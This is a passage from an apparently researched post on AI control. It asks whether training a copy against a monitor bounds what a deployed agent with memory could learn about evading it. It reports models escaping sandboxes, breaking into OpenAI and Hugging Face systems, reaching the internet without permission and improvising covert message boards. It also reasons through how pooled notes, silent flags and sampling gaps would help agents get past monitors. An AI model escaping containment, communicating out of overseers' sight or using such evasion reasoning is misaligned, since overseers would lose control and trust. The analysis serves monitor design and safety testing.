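AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly all attempts when escaping required the most complicated actions.

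The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The 45% is the better guide to what the model can do. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so neither rate describes the released product. The result shows that a model's chances against an action-only monitor can improve without any change in how well it controls its reasoning.

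### Do more controllable models do better against monitors?

Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability. A model that reasons entirely in lowercase is controlling its reasoning without hiding anything. A low score also doesn't prove that a model can't control its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that a model might fail to do so when a user asks but still be able to for its own purposes. OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use models that already pursue bad goals, and that CoT-Control covers only a narrow set of instructions.

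Comparisons between models give mixed results on whether more control over reasoning helps against monitors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more controllable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did even better against reasoning monitors in some tests, according to its November system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But Инк reports that in some trials in OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful against monitors.

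Even the Astra comparison can't isolate the effect of control, because other things also changed between the two models. Astra needs less written reasoning, so it might reveal less without controlling what it writes. A better experiment would increase one model's controllability, change nothing else, and run the same monitor on both versions. Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuned models would be suitable, but that study measured only controllability, and monitorability was left for later work.

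Monitors usually do better when they can read a model's reasoning, but not always. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of cases or explain the drop in detection. AISI says models from the same family may share blind spots. So a tester who sees a monitor fail can't assume the model used any skill to defeat it.

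### How more control narrows the gap

The most relevant evidence for premise 3 is how models use information given in a prompt, since an agent's notes reach it the same way. Such information now has an effect that it mostly lacked before. In March, telling models about monitoring barely improved their control over their reasoning. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI told Astra its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote less of it or changed it, and that its monitorability fell further when researchers instructed it to evade the monitor.

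A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken a monitor. Suppose a monitor that reads reasoning has a true positive rate of 90%, and an agent's notes reveal exactly what it looks for. Suppose also that the agent escapes the monitor whenever it controls its reasoning, and that its CoT-Control score is the probability that it does so. The true positive rate would then fall only to 88% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, which scores 1.7%, but to 35% for Astra, which scores 60.9%. The last two assumptions are crude, and 35% is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

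Suppose that a copy trained on the verdicts lowers the true positive rate to 40%. A tester who concludes that the monitor would catch at least 40% of a remembering agent's attempts is right about the first model, by a wide margin, but wrong about the second. When control was rare, training could produce behaviour that memory alone could not, so a trained copy gave a poor prediction but a fairly safe bound for monitors that read reasoning. Greater control should make the prediction more accurate, but it also shrinks the margin. An agent's inability to act on its notes used to compensate for a training run that was too short or had missed a strategy, but testers can rely on that less with each new model.

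## How learning in deployment differs from learning in training

Premise 4 is that deployment gives a model no better chance to learn about a monitor than training did. In the earlier example, the notebook copy received its 50 verdicts as reliably as the trained copy did. Learning can be harder for a real deployed agent than it was in training, because the agent may never find out that a monitor flagged it, may get few further attempts after being caught, and may be taking notes on a monitor that its operators are about to revise. But deployed agents can share records, keep their notes when the developer replaces the model, and read about the people who respond to alerts.

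### Does the model find out?

When researchers train a model against a monitor, every attempt gets a score. In deployment, feedback depends on what the operator does with a flag. Blocking an action gives the clearest feedback, because a refusal from a system like OpenAI's Auto-review immediately shows the agent which command caused the problem. A flag that is only logged gives the agent no feedback. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor that reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. An agent could have kept complete notes on every session and still had no indication of which ones people had looked into.

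Some feedback in deployment is incomplete. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI's monitors can pause some conversations in its external products and give the user information to review. A pause shows that something was wrong but not necessarily what. If an agent runs a command every ten seconds and the pause comes 15 minutes after the action that caused it, any of 90 commands could be responsible.

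Silent flags can also fill a record with false successes. Suppose a monitor catches a share *t* of attempts, and the agent finds out about a share *v* of those catches. If the agent has heard nothing about an attempt, the probability that it really got past the monitor is

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *tv*).

If the monitor catches 90% of attempts (*t* = 90%), the share of silent attempts that really went uncaught is 100% when the agent hears of every catch, 53% when it hears of nine in ten, and 18% when it hears of half. In the last case, if the agent recorded silence as success, 82% of the successes it recorded would be false, and any rule it drew from them would mostly describe attempts that the monitor had caught. A more careful agent could record silence as "unknown", but it would learn more slowly.

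Not every flag should be silent, because a monitor that only writes to a log doesn't stop the action. When an action is dangerous, stopping it matters more than what the agent learns.

The training in premise 4 is also a special run by a tester, and it can differ greatly from the training that produces a commercial model. When a training sample triggers one of OpenAI's misalignment monitors, the company keeps the sample and leaves the reward unchanged, according to NDTV Profit, so that models have no incentive to hide misconduct. Other parts of the reward can still penalise bad behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines under which graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment but can't see the model's reasoning. A commercial model may therefore have learned a lot about graders and almost nothing about the monitor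 by its release, so a tester can't assume that ordinary training has already taught it everything it could learn.

### What a catch costs

In a training run, a caught attempt lowers a number, and the next attempt begins as if nothing had happened. In deployment, a catch can lead to an investigation, retraining or withdrawal of the model. If the monitor catches each attempt independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all pass is

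(1 − *p*)^*n*,

and the first catch comes on average at attempt 1/*p*. With *p* at 0.5, ten attempts all pass about 0.1% of the time, and the first catch comes on average at the second attempt.

If the agent can no longer learn after it is first caught, its record will be very short. Each verdict carries *H*(*p*) bits on average, by the formula given earlier, so the record up to and including the first catch carries *H*(*p*)/*p* bits on average.

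| Chance of a catch per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all pass | Average number of attempts up to the first catch | Average information by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 50 | 7.1 bits |
| 10% | 35% | 10 | 4.7 bits |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0 bits |
| 90% | one in ten billion | 1.1 | 0.5 bits |

Cundy and Gleave's training runs had 150,000 graded answers. If only 5% of those were lies, and the detector caught 90% of them, the verdicts on the lies would still carry up to about 3,500 bits, compared with half a bit for the agent in the last row. On these assumptions, premise 4 holds by a wide margin.

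The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. A monitor that catches half of all attempts might have a separate 50% chance of catching each one, or it might always catch half of the kinds of misbehaviour and never catch the rest. In the second case, an agent that picks one kind at random and repeats it ten times has a 50% chance of passing every time, not 0.1%. Real monitors seem to fall between these extremes, since their misses tend to follow patterns. The 0.1% figure is therefore too low for an agent that repeats whatever worked before.

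The table also holds only if someone acts on what a monitor catches. In July 2026, during internal tests of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, one earlier warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to one of the tests, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

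If people act on only a share *r* of catches, the probability of stopping an attempt is *p* × *r*. If they act on one catch in ten, a monitor that catches 90% of attempts stops an agent on average at its 11th attempt instead of its first or second. False alarms are one reason *r* may be low. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says that false alarms keep OpenAI from alerting staff around the clock about every kind of work.

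When OpenAI did respond to the July incident, the disruption to its work was large. It quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). In a separate case, OpenAI had paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026). It then used those failures to build new tests.

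Attempts can have consequences in commercial training too. A model in training reached the internet without permission on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. But a small model in a training-substitute experiment can fail 100,000 times in a sandbox without anyone pausing the experiment.

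It is less clear whether these costs would make an agent more cautious. Most of them fall on the company, and an agent can take them into account only if it knows about them and they affect something it is trying to achieve. There is some evidence that models behave differently in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how a test will grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for, so it may not reflect caution about real consequences. Whatever the cause, a tester shouldn't assume that a trained copy would make attempts as often in deployment as it does in the test.

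### A monitor that doesn't stay the same

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector scored a given answer the same way throughout training. Deployed monitors change, and OpenAI's changed a lot after July. Before the incident, its chain-of-thought monitors covered many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

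In the new system, small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive reviewers, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers.

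OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall, or true positive rate, for the same kinds of behaviour, then reviewed millions of earlier attempts. An action that passed in May could therefore be caught in August, long after an agent had recorded it as a success. An agent's notes on the old monitor would also have become much less useful. The notes about misses would probably have gone out of date first, because operators have good reason to fix a miss when they find one but little reason to make a monitor stop catching something. If each revision fixed 30% of the remaining misses in an agent's notes, only about a third would be left after three revisions.

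The new design also makes it risky for an agent to rely on the same gap repeatedly. NDTV Profit reports that where the classifiers come first, OpenAI still sends the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity they clear. An agent that relied on a gap in the classifiers 50 times would have a 92% chance of having at least one of those attempts sent to a stronger monitor.

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July through the revised system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the company had revised its monitors with that incident in mind. The September escape is a fairer test because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But this is only one case, and neither case involved an agent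 known to have kept notes on the monitor.

Revising a monitor can open gaps as well as close them. According to Diario TI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. An operator who switched to a cheaper model to save some of that 20% might unintentionally lose catches. An agent still receiving verdicts could notice the change, unlike a copy trained against the old monitor. A bound from the training substitute therefore applies to only one version of a monitor, and the tester should repeat the run after any substantial revision.

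### What favours a model that remembers

Deployment is generally a poor place for an agent working alone to learn about a monitor, but this is less true for a thousand agents with a shared record.

The July incident shows that agents can start sharing records without anyone planning it. In May, an agent in a training run left a note in a shared software store, asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes, added their own, and turned the store into a message board. OpenAI says that such unauthorised communication often began with a note an agent had left as external memory, usually for its own use. Agents went to the board mostly when they were stuck. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 22% of test tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent that a monitor keeps blocking is also stuck, so it might have a similar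 reason to look for other agents' notes.

Agents can learn more about what a monitor misses by sharing records of their attempts. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and each agent stops the first time it is caught, nine in ten agents never get an attempt past it. But 1,000 such agents would make about 1,111 attempts in total, and about 111 would get through. Those successes would be of little use in separate records, but together in a shared record they would be a substantial collection of the monitor's misses.

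Pooling lessons across copies works only while catching one copy doesn't stop the others. If one serious catch leads the developer to stop every copy, running more copies makes it likely that they will all be stopped sooner. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Other agents' notes can also be wrong, or an agent may refuse to use them. In July, some agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left.

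Notes can also outlast the model that wrote them, so a developer who retrains or replaces a model after a monitor catches it has to decide separately what to do with its notes.

Clearing the notes isn't always enough either. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the software store in early July, they wiped the message board as a side effect. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board using a different method. Those agents ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels, which would explain why the habit survived the loss of the notes. This is one incident and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a deployed model can carry some of its experience in its weights and some in a shared record.

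An agent that works inside a company can learn about more than the monitor's verdicts. OpenAI's employees can give models access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure. An agent with that access might read which systems a monitor covers or how staff handle alerts, information that bare verdicts in training wouldn't contain. What it learns this way may be wrong. In July, some agents read the published paper and code for their test and concluded that a correct answer wouldn't count unless they had found it in the intended way, so they kept breaking into systems for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's internal grader, unlike the published one, didn't check how they had found the answer, so the extra work gained them nothing.

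Another risk is that a model might hold back during training, a possibility that Braun, Jang and colleagues discuss in *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*. If it did, the result would no longer be an upper bound.

A tester can roughly estimate how these conditions balance for a particular product. Suppose a million agents are in use, 1% of them make one forbidden attempt each month, and an agent learns the verdict half the time. Together they would collect 5,000 verdicts a month and need two and a half years to match the 150,000 graded answers in one of Cundy and Gleave's runs. Over the same period, a single agent would average 0.15 verdicts. Premise 4 is therefore very plausible when agents keep separate notebooks, but doubtful when they pool their records and the training run is short.

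### The same attempts for four groups

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections involved different models, tasks or amounts of data. A matched test would give the same graded attempts to copies of one model and vary only how the copies receive them:

1. The tester trains a model against the original monitor and saves every attempt with its verdict.
2. Three fresh copies of the starting model form the other groups. One gets no record, one gets the whole record in its prompt, and one gets a memory system that retrieves entries from it. The trained model, with no record, is the fourth group.
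3. All four groups do the same new tasks and receive no further verdicts. A program that can recognise the misbehaviour counts how often each group attempts it.
4. The original monitor and one that played no part in training both score the same transcripts.

The tester should freeze the memory during the test, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their snapshots, and repeat the procedure with several random seeds. Starting with 50 attempts and working up to thousands makes sense, although the second group has to drop out when the record no longer fits in its prompt.

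A further control would separate the effect of knowledge about the monitor from the effect of everything else in a record. The tester would repeat the whole procedure with verdicts assigned at random, at the same overall catch rate. These records would still show which tools worked and where the files were, but not what the monitor reacts to. Any effect that appears with both real and random verdicts must have a cause other than knowledge of the monitor.

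The test needs a fair amount of misbehaviour. With 200 attempts at misbehaviour per group, a difference between catch rates of 90% and 80% would be about three times its standard error. If the model misbehaves on 5% of tasks, each group needs 4,000 tasks to produce that many attempts. If a group stops misbehaving, the monitors have nothing to score, but the tester can still ask the model to predict the original monitor's verdicts on new examples. This measures what the model has learned without requiring it to misbehave.

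| Premise | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory mainly provides knowledge of catches | Real verdicts change the behaviour of the groups with records much more than random ones do | Random verdicts change it about as much |
| 2. Training provides that knowledge | The trained group predicts verdicts about as well as the groups with records, and much better than the group without one | It predicts no better than the group without a record, although the groups with records do |
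| 3. Training and memory lead to the same behaviour | The trained group and the groups with records make attempts equally often, and each monitor catches equal shares of them | The groups differ in how often they make attempts, or differ in how often the unseen monitor catches them |
| 4. Deployment offers no better chance to learn | After a further period under deployment conditions, the monitor still catches the groups with records at least as often as the trained group | The monitor catches them less often than the trained group |

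An upper bound requires weaker assumptions than premise 3. It is enough that each monitor catches the trained group no more often than it catches the groups with records, and that the trained group makes attempts at least as often as those groups do.

Testing premise 4 requires a second stage because the first gives every group the same number of verdicts, and deployment might not. In the second stage, the groups with records would keep working and taking notes while the trained group stayed unchanged. The tester could introduce the conditions one at a time: silent flags, a pause after each catch, a revised monitor, and then a record shared between copies. If the groups match in the first stage and differ only in the second, the tester can keep the method and train on more verdicts. If they already differ in the first stage, more verdicts may not remove the difference.
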